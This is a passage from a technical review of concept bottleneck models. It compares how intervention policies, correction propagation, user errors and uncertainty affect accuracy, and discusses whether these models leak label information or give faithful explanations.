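Models with similar AUCs can require very different amounts of effort. Suppose a bird model's accuracy rises steadily from 70% to 100% over the first 10 of 112 corrections. Its AUC is 98.5%. A model that needs 20 corrections for the same rise has an AUC of 97.2%. The difference is only 1.3 percentage points because both models stay at 100% accuracy for most of the 112 corrections.

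Accuracy at the right end of the curve, where the user has corrected every concept, does not measure propagation because no predictions remain to update. A hard bottleneck then passes the true concept vector to the label predictor, so accuracy depends only on that predictor.

### Choosing the next concept

An intervention policy decides which concept the user corrects next. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared several policies on standard CBMs. On CUB, halving the label error took 43 corrections when concepts were chosen at random and 12 under the uncertainty policy, which picks the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. When each correction covered a whole group of concepts, such as all wing colors, the random policy needed 11 of the 28 groups and the uncertainty policy needed 7.

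An uncertain concept may be irrelevant to the label. Suppose a bird belongs to species A with probability 0.8 and to species B with probability 0.2. Only species A has a black crown, and half the birds of either species have grey legs. The uncertainty policy asks about the legs, since their probability is 0.5, but the answer doesn't help to identify the species. A question about the crown would settle it. The expected information gain policy compares the entropy of the label before and after each possible answer:

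$$\mathrm{IG}_i = H(y \mid x) - \big[\,p_i\, H(y \mid x, c_i = 1) + (1 - p_i)\, H(y \mid x, c_i = 0)\,\big].$$

The information gain is 0 bits for the legs and 0.72 bits for the crown. Computing it for all 112 bird concepts takes over 200 runs of the label predictor, but this requires little compute if the predictor is a single linear layer. In a joint model, the calculation also includes what each answer implies about the other concepts.

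Shin and colleagues also tested a policy that first corrects the concept whose predicted value is furthest from the true one. It did exceptionally well, but it requires knowing the true values in advance. A person who scans the list for obvious mistakes may come close to this policy. If so, simulations with the other policies underestimate how much a few corrections achieve.

### Choice and propagation compared

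The random policy shows the effect of propagation more directly because it removes any advantage from choosing which concepts to correct. In Hoffmann and colleagues' results on CUB, correcting uncertain concepts first, rather than in random order, adds 6.2 percentage points to the standard CBM's intervention AUC. Replacing the CBM with an SCBM that uses the confidence region rule adds between 0.3 and 2.7 points in random order, and about one point with uncertain concepts first. By this measure, the order of corrections matters more than propagation.

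Propagation appears more useful over the first few corrections. In Park's runs on CUB, five uncertainty-based corrections raised the hard CBM's label accuracy from 67.3% to 76.8%. The amortized SCBM started at 69.9% and reached 76.1% with five random corrections and about 88% with five uncertainty-based ones. Uncertainty-based choice alone therefore added about 10 points, propagation with random choice about 6, and the two combined about 18.

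The combination works well partly because propagation improves the choice of which concept to query next. When a user confirms that a bird has a yellow breast, a joint model might raise the probability of a yellow belly from 0.6 to 0.92, and the uncertainty policy then selects a different concept. In a standard CBM, the probability stays at 0.6, so the policy may select the belly next.

### SCBM against earlier models

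Vandenhirtz and colleagues plotted intervention curves for five models on the synthetic data, CUB and CIFAR-10. When they corrected the most uncertain concepts first, SCBM's concept accuracy rose much more steeply than that of the hard CBM, CEM or the autoregressive CBM. Its label accuracy also rose faster, especially over the first few corrections. The amortized SCBM did better than the global one on the image datasets, but the global one was slightly ahead on the synthetic data, where the generator uses one fixed covariance. When they corrected concepts in random order, all the curves were flatter, but SCBM still led.

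CEM responded less well to corrections, but it was trained without RandInt, the procedure that prepares it for them. The autoregressive CBM did better than the hard CBM but matched or overtook SCBM only when the user had corrected nearly all concepts. Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute its catching up to its training, in which the label predictor learns from true concepts. This fits the reasoning that the way a model links its concepts no longer matters at the right end of the curve.

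Training the two parts separately can also cause problems. On CIFAR-100, the autoregressive model's label accuracy initially fell as the user corrected concepts. At that stage, the label predictor receives a mix of true and predicted concept values. Vandenhirtz and colleagues suspect that the predictor, which was trained on true values, fits poorly with predicted ones when CLIP's concept labels are noisy.

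When concepts were corrected in random order on CIFAR-10, the first corrections improved SCBM's concept accuracy without a matching gain in label accuracy. Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute this to noise in CLIP's labels, while Park attributes similar drops under the uncertainty policy to SCBM's large logit shifts. LC-CBM improved steadily with the same noisy labels, which supports Park's explanation. However, LC-CBM was also trained with an extra loss for the label predictor, so the shifts may not be the only cause.

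### Results with latent classes

Park reports that after five uncertainty-based corrections on CUB, label accuracy was 96.9% for LC-CBM, 87.5% for SCBM and 76.8% for the hard CBM. These are average gains of about 4.9, 3.5 and 1.9 percentage points per correction over the models' starting accuracies, using the amortized version for SCBM. The table gives the intervention AUC on all four datasets.

| Data | Policy | Hard CBM | Amortized SCBM | LC-CBM |
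|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Uncertainty | 70.8% | 74.8% | 76.9% |
| | Information gain | 74.1% | 75.3% | 78.3% |
| CUB | Uncertainty | 96.0% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| | Information gain | 96.2% | 97.7% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uncertainty | 81.9% | 83.0% | 84.5% |
| | Information gain | 83.3% | 84.2% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Uncertainty | 45.2% | 48.5% | 51.0% |

LC-CBM leads in every row, and Park found the same when concepts were corrected in random order on the three datasets where he tested it. But on CIFAR-10, the hard CBM with the information gain policy slightly outperforms SCBM with the uncertainty policy, so choosing better concepts to correct can help as much as learning a covariance. The policy had an even larger effect on SCBM's first steps. Its label accuracy started at about 71%, and after five corrections it was 67.4% in random order, 71.4% with the uncertainty policy and 78.7%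 with the information gain policy.

On CUB, the two policies perform about equally. With species-level labels, a concept is usually uncertain because the candidate species differ on it, so asking about it helps tell them apart. On CIFAR-10, a concept may be uncertain for reasons unrelated to the class.

The species-level labels also help explain why five answers are enough for LC-CBM. Identifying one of 200 equally likely species from the answers alone would take at least eight yes-or-no questions, but the photograph has usually ruled out most species already. A model that has learned each species' concept vector can use the answers to narrow down the rest.

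The simulated user in this setup always gives the species' typical value, even if the bird in the photograph looks different. Shin and colleagues describe black terns, most of which have black underparts in the dataset, though a minority have white ones. A model trained on majority-vote labels may identify a white-bellied tern correctly only if it wrongly predicts black underparts. A user who truthfully reports white underparts can then cause the model to misidentify the bird. In a model that propagates interventions, the same report would also shift predictions for related concepts away from the black tern's typical values.

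### How much the auxiliary loss explains

In the main comparison, only LC-CBM had the auxiliary loss, which trains the label predictor on true concepts. Park also trained all three models with and without this loss on CIFAR-10. The figures are intervention AUCs under the uncertainty policy.

| Model | Without the auxiliary loss | With the auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 81.9% | 82.9% |
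| Amortized SCBM | 83.0% | 84.0% |
| LC-CBM | 82.7% | 84.5% |

LC-CBM's published lead over SCBM on CIFAR-10 is 1.5 points, but about two thirds of it disappears when SCBM is also trained with the loss. The hard CBM trained with the loss scores slightly higher than LC-CBM trained without it.

Propagation still has an effect when the loss is matched. On CIFAR-10, LC-CBM beats the hard CBM by 1.6 points when both have the loss and by 0.8 when neither does. On CUB, its lead in the first five steps is probably too large for the loss to explain, because the label predictor still works mostly with predicted concepts at that stage. This is an inference, since Park ran the matched comparison only on CIFAR-10.

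Starting accuracy also affects the AUC. On CIFAR-10, LC-CBM's AUC is 13.2 points above its starting accuracy with 200 latent classes, and 13.8 points above it with one latent class, which removes all propagation. The latent classes therefore raise the whole accuracy curve without making it rise faster on average. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures are 11.0 and 9.0 points over the first 100 corrections. This comparison somewhat disadvantages the model that starts higher, because it has less room to improve.

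### Learning to propagate without a joint distribution

Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, take a more direct route. They add a small neural network $v$ that receives the concept vector $\tilde c$, with the user's corrections already inserted, and outputs revised predictions for all concepts. The model keeps the user's values for the corrected set $S$ and uses the network's output for the rest:

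$$\hat c_i' = \begin{cases} v_i(\tilde c) & \text{if } i \notin S, \\ c_i & \text{if } i \in S. \end{cases}$$

Training simulates a user who corrects one concept after another. After each correction, it penalizes the difference between the revised predictions and the true labels. This needs no data beyond the usual concept labels. The network can be added to a trained CBM or CEM, like the post-hoc SCBM.

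On CUB, a CBM with sequential training reached 93.9% label accuracy after about 16 corrections with realignment and about 24 without. Each correction covered one of 28 concept groups, so these counts are not comparable with Park's. On AwA2, reaching 98% took 12 corrections with realignment and 19 without. Realignment had a stronger effect on the concepts. Reducing the concept loss on AwA2 to a tenth took about 16 corrections with realignment and more than 60 without. On CelebA, with only eight noisy concepts, the gains were small.

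Singhi and colleagues also separated the two benefits of propagation. In one version, the label predictor received the revised concepts but the uncertainty policy kept using the original predictions. This helped somewhat, but the gain was much larger when the policy also used the revised predictions.

Their results also give reason for caution about the label predictor. They report the total area under each curve, and dividing it by the 28 steps on CUB gives an average accuracy.

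| Training of the label predictor | Without realignment | With realignment |
|---|---|---|
| On predicted concepts (sequential) | 87.9% | 89.7% |
| On true concepts (independent) | 94.8% | 95.7% |

Both rows use the same concept predictor. Training the label predictor on true concepts adds 6.9 points, almost four times as much as realignment adds to the sequential model. Shin and colleagues likewise found that corrections generally work best with independent training. On SkinCon, a dataset of skin disease images, corrections increased the error of models trained sequentially or jointly.

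Realignment shows that propagating corrections doesn't require a joint distribution, but the method has drawbacks. The network learns from the corrections used in training, so it works less well if the policy for choosing them changes. A network trained with the uncertainty policy and used with random corrections did notably worse than one trained with random corrections. Its input is only a vector of numbers, in which a user's 1 is almost the same as a confident prediction of 0.99. It also gives no probability for a whole concept vector. Neither Vandenhirtz and colleagues nor Park included realignment as a baseline, so its efficiency relative to SCBM and LC-CBM is unclear.

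### When users make mistakes

Propagation spreads wrong answers as well as right ones. In Park's simulations, users gave the wrong answer 10% or 20% of the time. The models either treated every answer as correct or accounted for the known error rate. The table shows the intervention AUC.

| Model | Treatment of answers | CUB, 10% errors | CUB, 20% errors | CIFAR-10, 10% errors | CIFAR-10, 20% errors |
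|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | Trusts them | 92.9% | 83.0% | 75.1% | 66.6% |
| | Allows for errors | 83.4% | 75.5% | 78.5% | 74.6% |
| Amortized SCBM | Trusts them | 94.2% | 82.7% | 75.9% | 67.1% |
| | Allows for errors | 91.1% | 84.0% | 80.3% | 76.9% |
| LC-CBM | Trusts them | 95.9% | 82.3% | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| | Allows for errors | 97.4% | 93.7% | 81.5% | 78.5% |

When 10% of the answers are wrong and the models treat every answer as correct, the models that link concepts keep some of their advantage. At 20% errors, the advantage disappears on CUB, where LC-CBM scores slightly lower than the hard CBM. On CIFAR-10, all three AUCs at this error rate are below the models' accuracy before any correction, so the answers reduce accuracy on average.

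These averages include steps that a sensible user would skip. A user who sets all 112 bird concepts and is wrong 20% of the time enters about 22 wrong values, while the hard CBM alone gets only about five wrong. The same user can still help with the most uncertain concepts, where the model is little better than chance.

Allowing for errors raises LC-CBM's AUC on CUB from 82.3% to 93.7% at a 20% error rate. LC-CBM checks each answer against the photograph and the other answers, so one that fits neither has little influence. The comparison is not quite fair to the hard CBM, which replaces its own prediction with 0.8 for a "yes" and 0.2 for a "no". If it gives "yellow belly" a probability of 0.98 and the user says no, Bayes' rule applied to this concept alone would lower the probability to 0.92, but the hard CBM sets it to 0.2. A hard CBM that used Bayes' rule for each concept separately would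 show how much of LC-CBM's advantage comes from linking the concepts.

All the models also received the exact error rate, and every answer was equally likely to be wrong. Real mistakes tend to cluster on concepts that are hard to judge.

### When users are unsure

Some users know they are unsure and would rather give a probability. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) tested how CBMs and CEMs handle such answers. On images of digits and on chest x-rays, models trained on definite concept labels benefited much less from uncertain corrections than from certain ones. Training on uncertain labels helped, but too much uncertainty made the models worse.

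Collins and colleagues had to convert the certainty ratings of CUB's annotators into numbers, and the probability they chose for "probably" had a large effect on label accuracy. To get more precise answers, they asked 89 people to give probabilities for every concept group in two bird photographs each, which produced 4,984 sets. Most people were reasonably calibrated, although some were far off. On average, people's low probabilities were too low and their high ones too high. Some of these probabilities, when given to CEMs as corrections, turned a wrong classification into a right one, and others did the opposite.

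LC-CBM could weigh each answer by the user's confidence, treating a "yes" with 70% confidence as an answer with a 30% error rate. But Park tested only fixed error rates, and overconfident users would still have too much influence.

A user may also be unable to see the part of the image that a concept describes. A common practice is to set the concept to 0, which marks it as absent, even though a bird with hidden wings may still belong to a black-winged species. When Shin and colleagues did this on CUB photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, the label error rose to more than seven times its original value. Leaving such concepts alone is safer, and propagation is useful here because the user can correct the concept for a visible part and let the model update the concepts for hidden parts.

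### Corrections by an expert and by a language model

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic benchmark in which the rule connecting concepts and labels is known exactly. One task is to classify pictures of fictional robots as Glorps or Drents by their body parts. Corrections came from the true labels, from a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept, or from a language model given the picture. The table shows label accuracy when the models used the seven concepts in the true rule.

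| Model | No corrections | Up to one: perfect | Up to one: expert | Up to one: language model | All: perfect | All: expert | All: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 84.5% | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| CEM | 84.2% | 87.8% | 85.4% | 82.3% | 89.2% | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| ProbCBM | 86.8% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 82.9% | 90.2% | 84.3% | 82.3% |
| ECBM | 87.3% | 85.0% | 84.4% | 84.0% | 91.0% | 85.4% | 84.7% |

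A single perfect correction gives the CBM nearly all the accuracy it can gain from corrections. When the expert makes the corrections, stopping after one works better than continuing. ECBM is the only one of the four models that models dependence between its concepts, and a single perfect correction makes it less accurate. The benchmark does not include SCBM or LC-CBM, so it doesn't test the better-performing ways of propagating corrections.

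The language model was also right about 80% of the time but was much less useful. Across two sets of concepts, the CBM recovered 42% of the gain from perfect corrections with the expert and only 11% with the language model. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot has knees, the concept that most often needs correcting. When the experimenters swapped the expert's and the language model's answers for this concept alone, the CBM's gains switched too. A simulation with an overall error rate, like Park's, would not show this problem because it makes the answer about the knees as reliable as any other.

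Corrections can't make up for a missing concept. When the concept list included only some specific foot shapes and not the general difference between flat and pointed feet, the CBM reached 85.7% with every concept corrected, compared with 88% for a network without concepts.

In another task in the benchmark, the models check Sudoku boards and pass uncertain ones to a person. The score is the share of boards the models handle minus the share of concepts the person verifies, so unlike the AUC, it penalizes unnecessary corrections. ECBM's score rose from 53% to 67% when the person verified up to three concepts per uncertain board, but fell to 58% when the person verified all 27.

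### How people use corrections

Simulated users correct whatever concepts the policy selects. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, studied what people do when they choose what to correct. Across two experiments, 705 participants classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate, or sparrows as one of two species. The CBM used six concepts and correctly classified 80% of the items shown. The table gives the participants' accuracy.

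| Support from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that the user can change | 83% | 83% |

The option to change concepts made no significant difference to average accuracy in either experiment, partly because about a third of those who had it never used it. In the sparrow experiment, participants who used it were right 86% of the time, significantly more often than with the label alone. They were also right more often on images where they changed a concept (88%) than on images where they didn't (79%). More motivated people may have been more likely to use the option, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the results, because participants who used it in the email experiment showed no such advantage.

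Participants changed wrongly detected concepts more often than correctly detected ones, at rates of 33% and 5% for sparrows and 22% and 9% for emails. Concepts like "time pressure" in an email are more open to interpretation than a striped chest. Even at the sparrow rates, if one in five displayed concepts were wrong, almost four in ten changes would replace a correct value with a wrong one, though some of these changes may be experiments to see how the prediction responds.

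Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs are most helpful when the task is hard for the user, the concepts are easy to recognize, and the user is willing to interact. Their CBM didn't propagate corrections to other concepts, and with only six concepts, propagation would have saved little work. Participants in the sparrow task made about one change per image on average, so only the first steps of an intervention curve correspond to what they did.

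## Faithfulness and information leakage

A concept model is faithful if its label prediction depends on what the concepts mean. If a model predicts a Kentucky Warbler from the concepts "yellow breast" and "yellow belly", the prediction should depend only on whether those parts are yellow. Leakage makes a model unfaithful because the prediction also uses other information in the concept scores. Models that link their concepts have a further problem, because they can infer a concept that the photograph doesn't show.

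Accuracy and calibration don't guarantee faithfulness. Havasi and colleagues give the example of a model that tells cats from dogs using the concepts "fur" and "tail", which both animals have. Suppose it scores fur at 0.97 and tail at 0.95 for every cat, and fur at 0.95 and tail at 0.97 for every dog. All its concept predictions are correct and its calibration error is 4%, but the label predictor can identify the animal by checking which score is higher.

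*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) reports an extreme case on images of simple 3D shapes. Two soft CBMs that differed only in the weight of the concept loss predicted nearly every concept and label correctly. When the researchers replaced all concept scores with the true values, one model stayed at 100% label accuracy and the other fell by 67 percentage points. The concept predictions had already been right, so the replacement only changed values like 0.9 to 1, and the model that lost accuracy must have relied on the exact scores.

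### What can reach the label predictor

| Model | What the label prediction uses | How other information can enter |
|---|---|---|
| ProbCBM | 16 numbers per concept | Details of the embedding |
| SCBM and LC-CBM | Sampled zeros and ones | Concept probabilities shifted to help the label |
| ECBM | Concepts and the image | Class energy |
| Side-channel CBM | Named and unnamed binary concepts | Unnamed concepts |
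| Residual SCBM | Named concepts and binary residual variables | Residual variables |

ProbCBM's concept vectors can hold far more information than a yes or no. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) counts ProbCBM among the models that allow leakage and says its corrections leave the leaked information intact. But this is true only for the uncorrected concepts, because correcting a concept in ProbCBM replaces its whole vector with a fixed anchor.

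Binary samples can carry much less information. Parisini and colleagues state that hard CBMs, by which they mean models whose concept and label predictors are trained separately, can't leak. SCBM and LC-CBM train the two predictors jointly, which can reward leakage even with a hard bottleneck. Suppose half the birds in each of two species have a certain concept and the photographs don't reveal which birds have it, so its correct probability is always 0.5. The concept predictor could instead give 0.55 for species A and 0.45 for species B, while the label predictor predicts A when the sampled concept is present and B when it is absent. Averaged over many samples, the prediction then favors the right species for both, although the concept is unrelated to species. The concept loss rises by only 0.005, while the label loss falls by 0.095.

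ECBM's class energy connects the image to the label without going through the concepts, and Xu and colleagues found that on CUB it predicts species better alone than the full model does. Because ECBM searches for the concepts and the label together, a species favored by the class energy can also shift the concepts toward that species' typical values. The displayed concepts may then follow from the label instead of supporting it, though the small weight of the global energy keeps this effect weak.

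The side channel of Havasi and colleagues is deliberate. Their model learns a few unnamed binary concepts $z$ that supply what the named concepts $c$ lack. A small extra network learns to predict $z$ from $c$. If the user wants an explanation in terms of named concepts alone, the model draws $z$ from this network instead of from the image, so the image can affect the label only through $c$. The same network helps to estimate a completeness score,

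$$\text{completeness} = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)},$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If the concepts reveal 5.6 bits about the species and the concepts and image together reveal 7, completeness is 0.8. A low score warns that the named concepts can explain only part of the prediction.

The residual SCBM of Marcou and colleagues has no such switch. Its residual variables respond to corrections, but they still depend on the image after the user has corrected every concept. Its results on AwA2 with nine concepts showed that much of its prediction can rest on unnamed variables.

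### Shuffled labels and revealed concepts

Park tested for leakage by randomly reassigning the concept vectors among the training images and retraining each model. This preserves how often each concept occurs and which concepts tend to occur together, but removes any information the vectors carried about the image or its class. A model whose predictions depend on the meaning of its concepts should therefore do no better than chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100.

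With shuffled concept labels, LC-CBM and the hard CBM both scored 1.0% accuracy, SCBM scored 5.0%, and the label-free CBM scored 65.3%. The label-free CBM had scored 64.8% with correct labels, so its accuracy hardly depends on whether its concepts mean anything. Its two figures are not perfectly comparable, because Park had to switch off a filter that would have removed every concept learned from shuffled labels. The label-free CBM stays accurate because it computes continuous concept scores from CLIP's image features, and even scores fitted to random targets can preserve much of the information in those features.

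SCBM's 5.0% is small but doesn't fit its reputation for not leaking. Marcou and colleagues, for instance, use SCBM as a non-leaky baseline. The version tested on CIFAR-100 has one covariance matrix for all images, so the matrix can't encode the class of a particular image. The leaked information must pass through the mean logits, perhaps as in the example with 0.55 and 0.45. The result varied by about two percentage points between the three runs.

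A model can pass the shuffling test with one set of loss weights and fail with another. Lowering LC-CBM's concept weight on CIFAR-10 raised label accuracy and slightly lowered concept accuracy. Leakage would produce this pattern, but so would a better compromise between the two tasks. Running the shuffling test at both weights would help distinguish these explanations.

Park's other test uses models trained on correct labels. It compares label accuracy under the model's own concept predictions with accuracy after every concept is set to its true value. Accuracy rose for LC-CBM, the hard CBM and SCBM, and fell sharply for the label-free CBM. On CIFAR-10, the label-free CBM's accuracy started at 86.7% and averaged 66.5% over all correction steps, while LC-CBM's started at 87.7% and averaged 89.6%.

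Accuracy can fall after a correction for reasons other than leakage. The label-free CBM has no natural value for "present", so Park substitutes the average score of training images that have the concept. A full set of such averages may be unlike any input the label predictor was trained on. A rise in accuracy doesn't rule out leakage either, as Parisini and colleagues point out. A label predictor can use extra information before a correction and still predict accurately from the corrected values.

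### Measuring leakage in bits

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage directly as excess information. For concept $i$, with score $\hat c_i$ and true value $c_i$, their concepts-task leakage is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $H(y)$ is the entropy of the label. In the example of cats and dogs, suppose both are equally common. The true value of "fur" reveals nothing about the animal, since all of them have it, but the score reveals it completely. The leakage is therefore 1, the maximum, even though every concept prediction is correct. A companion measure, interconcept leakage, checks whether two scores reveal more about each other than the two true values do.

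Both measures were close to zero for hard CBMs. For soft CBMs, concepts-task leakage correlated with the accuracy lost when all concepts were corrected, with coefficients between 0.54 and 0.84 on six datasets. Raising the concept weight reduced leakage but never removed it. Leakage usually increased when the experimenters withheld about a third of the concepts, or when a linear label predictor had to learn a nonlinear rule. CEM leaked at every setting, and with more concept supervision, each concept's vector contained more information about the other concepts. All these datasets were synthetic and had at most six concepts.

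The interconcept leakage measure would be misleading for models that link concepts. If a bird's breast and belly are both hidden and the model infers them from the same clues, their scores will rise and fall together more closely than the true values do. The measure would count this as leakage even if both probabilities were correct.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, try to prevent leakage during training by penalizing $I(x; c)$, the information that the concept layer holds about the image, while rewarding information about the label. They measure leakage with the oracle impurity score. To compute it, they train small networks to predict each concept from the representation of another, then compare the results with predictions from the true concept values. The table shows the scores on CUB for the better of two versions of the penalty,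 with lower scores indicating less leakage.

| Model | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM, trained separately | 3.77 | 3.58 |
| Soft CBM, trained jointly | 4.69 | 2.00 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 3.90 | 2.72 |
| ProbCBM | 4.30 | 2.43 |

The penalty lowers every impurity score and raises ProbCBM's label accuracy from 71.8% to 74.1%. But the separately trained hard CBM scores 3.77, even though the label loss never influences its concept predictor. Parisini and colleagues had already objected that the impurity score is well above zero for such models and varies between repeated measurements of the same model. With the penalty, ProbCBM scores lower than the hard CBM, so the score must reflect something besides leakage of label information.

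It is also unclear why the penalty lowers impurity scores. Galliamov and colleagues found that some ordinary CBMs retained less information about the image than CBMs trained with the penalty, which was meant to reduce that information. They suggest that the ordinary models also discard useful information, but the finding means that stronger compression alone doesn't explain the lower impurity scores.

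### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary when the named concepts don't determine the label, and that it can be benign. For leakage to be benign, the extra variables must contain the information about the label that the concepts lack, and the information about each named concept must stay in the part that a correction changes.

The main example is a CBM with 22 bird concepts and 500 unnamed variables. Its training includes a loss on the label predicted when all concepts are set to their true values. The model identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a CBM without the extra variables, and the two predicted the concepts about equally well. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, almost as many as for two ordinary CBMs that differed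 only in their random starting values.

This shows that the model uses the named concepts much as an ordinary CBM does, but not that they explain most of its predictions, because 500 small weights can together affect a prediction more than five large ones. The gain of 26 percentage points suggests that the unnamed variables often determine the predicted species. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a CBM without leakage would explain no more and be much less accurate. This defense is reasonable if the user knows that the explanation is partial.

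A good response to corrections is weak evidence of faithfulness. In another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, an ordinary network trained without any concept loss learned to respond to corrections when the training procedure regularly set 22 of its units to the true concept values. A label predictor can thus learn to use the values a user enters without having relied on accurate concept predictions beforehand.

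Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, dispute that the two conditions make leakage benign. They construct cases in which one condition holds exactly and the other almost exactly, but correcting a concept to its true value raises the loss by an arbitrarily large amount. To see how a correction can do harm, suppose an unnamed variable flags photographs in which the model usually gets "yellow belly" wrong, and the label predictor reverses the concept whenever the flag is set. The species prediction is then right until a user enters the true value, which the label predictor also reverses, making the prediction wrong.

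Experiments on CUB used models with unnamed variables, trained on 80 different sets of 50 concepts, and 512 simulated correction orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting every concept helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss at some point exceeded its value before any correction. Adding a loss that penalizes harmful steps reduced this share to 51.4%. The average worst increase was small, at 0.0054 without the added loss and 0.0004 with it.

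Verghese and colleagues point out that corrections can do harm even when the concepts are complete. Correcting the breast to yellow while the belly stays black can create a combination absent from the label predictor's training data. A model that updates related concepts should produce fewer such combinations. The experiments don't test this, because the models left the other concepts and the unnamed variables unchanged.

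### A yellow belly inferred from the species

None of these tests settles whether an explanation may include a concept that the model has inferred from a guess at the label. Suppose a branch hides a bird's belly, and the model recognizes a Kentucky Warbler from the head and wings. It displays "yellow belly: 0.98" as a reason for its prediction. The case against this explanation has four premises:

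1. A faithful explanation states what the label prediction rests on.
2. "Yellow belly" tells the user that the model detected a yellow belly in the photograph.
3. The model actually inferred the yellow belly from its guess at the species.
4. The label predictor then treats the yellow belly as evidence for that species.

If all four are true, the explanation is circular, because the model supports its guess with a consequence of the guess.

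The first premise follows from the definition of faithfulness, but the second is open to dispute. CUB's labels describe the typical bird of a species, so "yellow belly" can mean that the bird has one, whether or not the photograph shows it. People also say that a warbler has a yellow belly when its belly is hidden from view. But many users will read a list of concepts next to a photograph as a list of observations.

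The third premise is a factual claim about the model, and the masking experiments of Raman and colleagues make it plausible for CUB. Masking the relevant body part had hardly more effect than masking an unrelated one. The standard CBM behaved the same way, so the problem doesn't originate in modelling dependence between concepts. LC-CBM makes the inference explicit, because each of its latent classes has a concept profile, and on CUB these classes can nearly coincide with species.

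The fourth premise depends on how the model combines its concepts. Suppose the visible parts give the warbler a probability of 0.7 and another species 0.3, and that five hidden parts are all yellow in the warbler but not in the other species. A model that captures this correlation samples all five parts as yellow with probability 0.7 and none as yellow with probability 0.3, so the label predictor gives the warbler 0.7, the same probability as the visible parts alone.

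A model that treats the concepts as independent draws each part separately, with a 0.7 probability of yellow. If the label predictor follows the majority of the five parts, the warbler's probability rises to 0.84, because the model treats one guess as five independent ones. Modeling dependence can remove this false support for the label, but the hidden parts then add no evidence, and it would be wrong to present them as reasons for the prediction.

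In LC-CBM, the label prediction can still be faithful in the narrow sense, because it depends only on whether the concepts are present and changes when a user corrects them. The explanation misleads only about where the concept values came from. Inferring a hidden part from visible ones is legitimate if the output marks it as inferred.

LC-CBM contains some of the information needed for such a disclosure. If the probability of a yellow belly is 0.98 in the warbler's latent class and 0.05 in the others, the displayed value depends mainly on the choice of latent class. If the probability is high in every class, the displayed value comes from the concept's own logit. Park's explanations display only the combined probability. Displaying the probability for each latent class would still not prove that the model detected the belly, because the concept's own logit can also depend on the head and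 wings.

The shuffling test can't detect whether a model infers concepts from the species instead of the relevant parts of the image. Shuffling removes the relationship between species and concepts, so a model that predicts the species first can't use that prediction to infer the concepts. The model's accuracy falls to chance, and it passes the test. With correct concept labels, the same model could still infer every concept from the species. The test only measures whether meaningless concepts can carry information about the label.

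In CUB, all photographs of a species have the same concept vector, so the labels give no training signal for using visual evidence from an individual bird's belly rather than inferring its concepts from the species. Shuffling concept labels within each species would therefore leave the training data unchanged. On data where members of a class differ, the same shuffle would remove the individual differences and keep the class averages. If a model retrained on those shuffled labels lost no concept accuracy, it would be relying on the class alone. Masking the relevant part of the bird, or testing on birds with unusual plumage, would also help show whether a model detects a concept in the image or infers it from the species.

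### What a covariance map or a latent profile explains

SCBM's global covariance matrix and LC-CBM's latent profiles both start from patterns in the data, though they can look like explanations of how a model reaches its predictions. Park sets the initial profiles from the concept labels alone, so before training they only summarize the dataset.

After training, the matrix and the profiles also describe part of the model, because they determine how correcting one concept changes the others. Neither shows what in the photograph led to the first prediction.

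Individual values in a profile also have no fixed meaning, because adding 1 to a concept's adjustment in every latent class and subtracting 1 from its image-based logit leaves all predictions the same. Only the differences between latent classes are informative. One of Park's latent classes groups phoebes, pewees and flycatchers with the Bank Swallow, all small, plain, brownish-gray birds. Park interprets such groups as species that are hard to tell apart. Comparing the groups with the model's mistakes could confirm this.

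An amortized covariance describes the model's uncertainty about one photograph, not just the dataset as a whole. Marcou and colleagues show that the covariances between concepts and residual variables differ between two animal images. They leave open what the residual variables represent, so readers can tell from the covariances that correcting a concept will change these variables, but not what the change means.

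Explanations of single predictions can leave out the dependence altogether. Park calculates how much concept $j$ contributes to label $y$ as

$$W_{yj}\,\big(p(c_j = 1 \mid x) - \bar p_j\big),$$

where $W_{yj}$ is the weight in the label predictor and $\bar p_j$ is the concept's average probability in the training data. For a Rose-breasted Grosbeak, the largest contributions come from the absence of a solid-colored belly and breast. Added to the label's logit for an average image, the contributions of all concepts give the expected logit, which depends only on the separate concept probabilities. The model's actual prediction averages label probabilities over whole concept vectors, so it also depends on which concepts occur together.

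The model's prediction and the expected logits can disagree. In the earlier bird example, species A has a yellow breast and belly, species B has neither, and only species C has exactly one yellow part. If each part has a 0.5 probability of being yellow but the two always match, the model splits its prediction between A and B. The expected logits are those of a bird with one yellow part, so they favor C, to which the model gives almost no probability.
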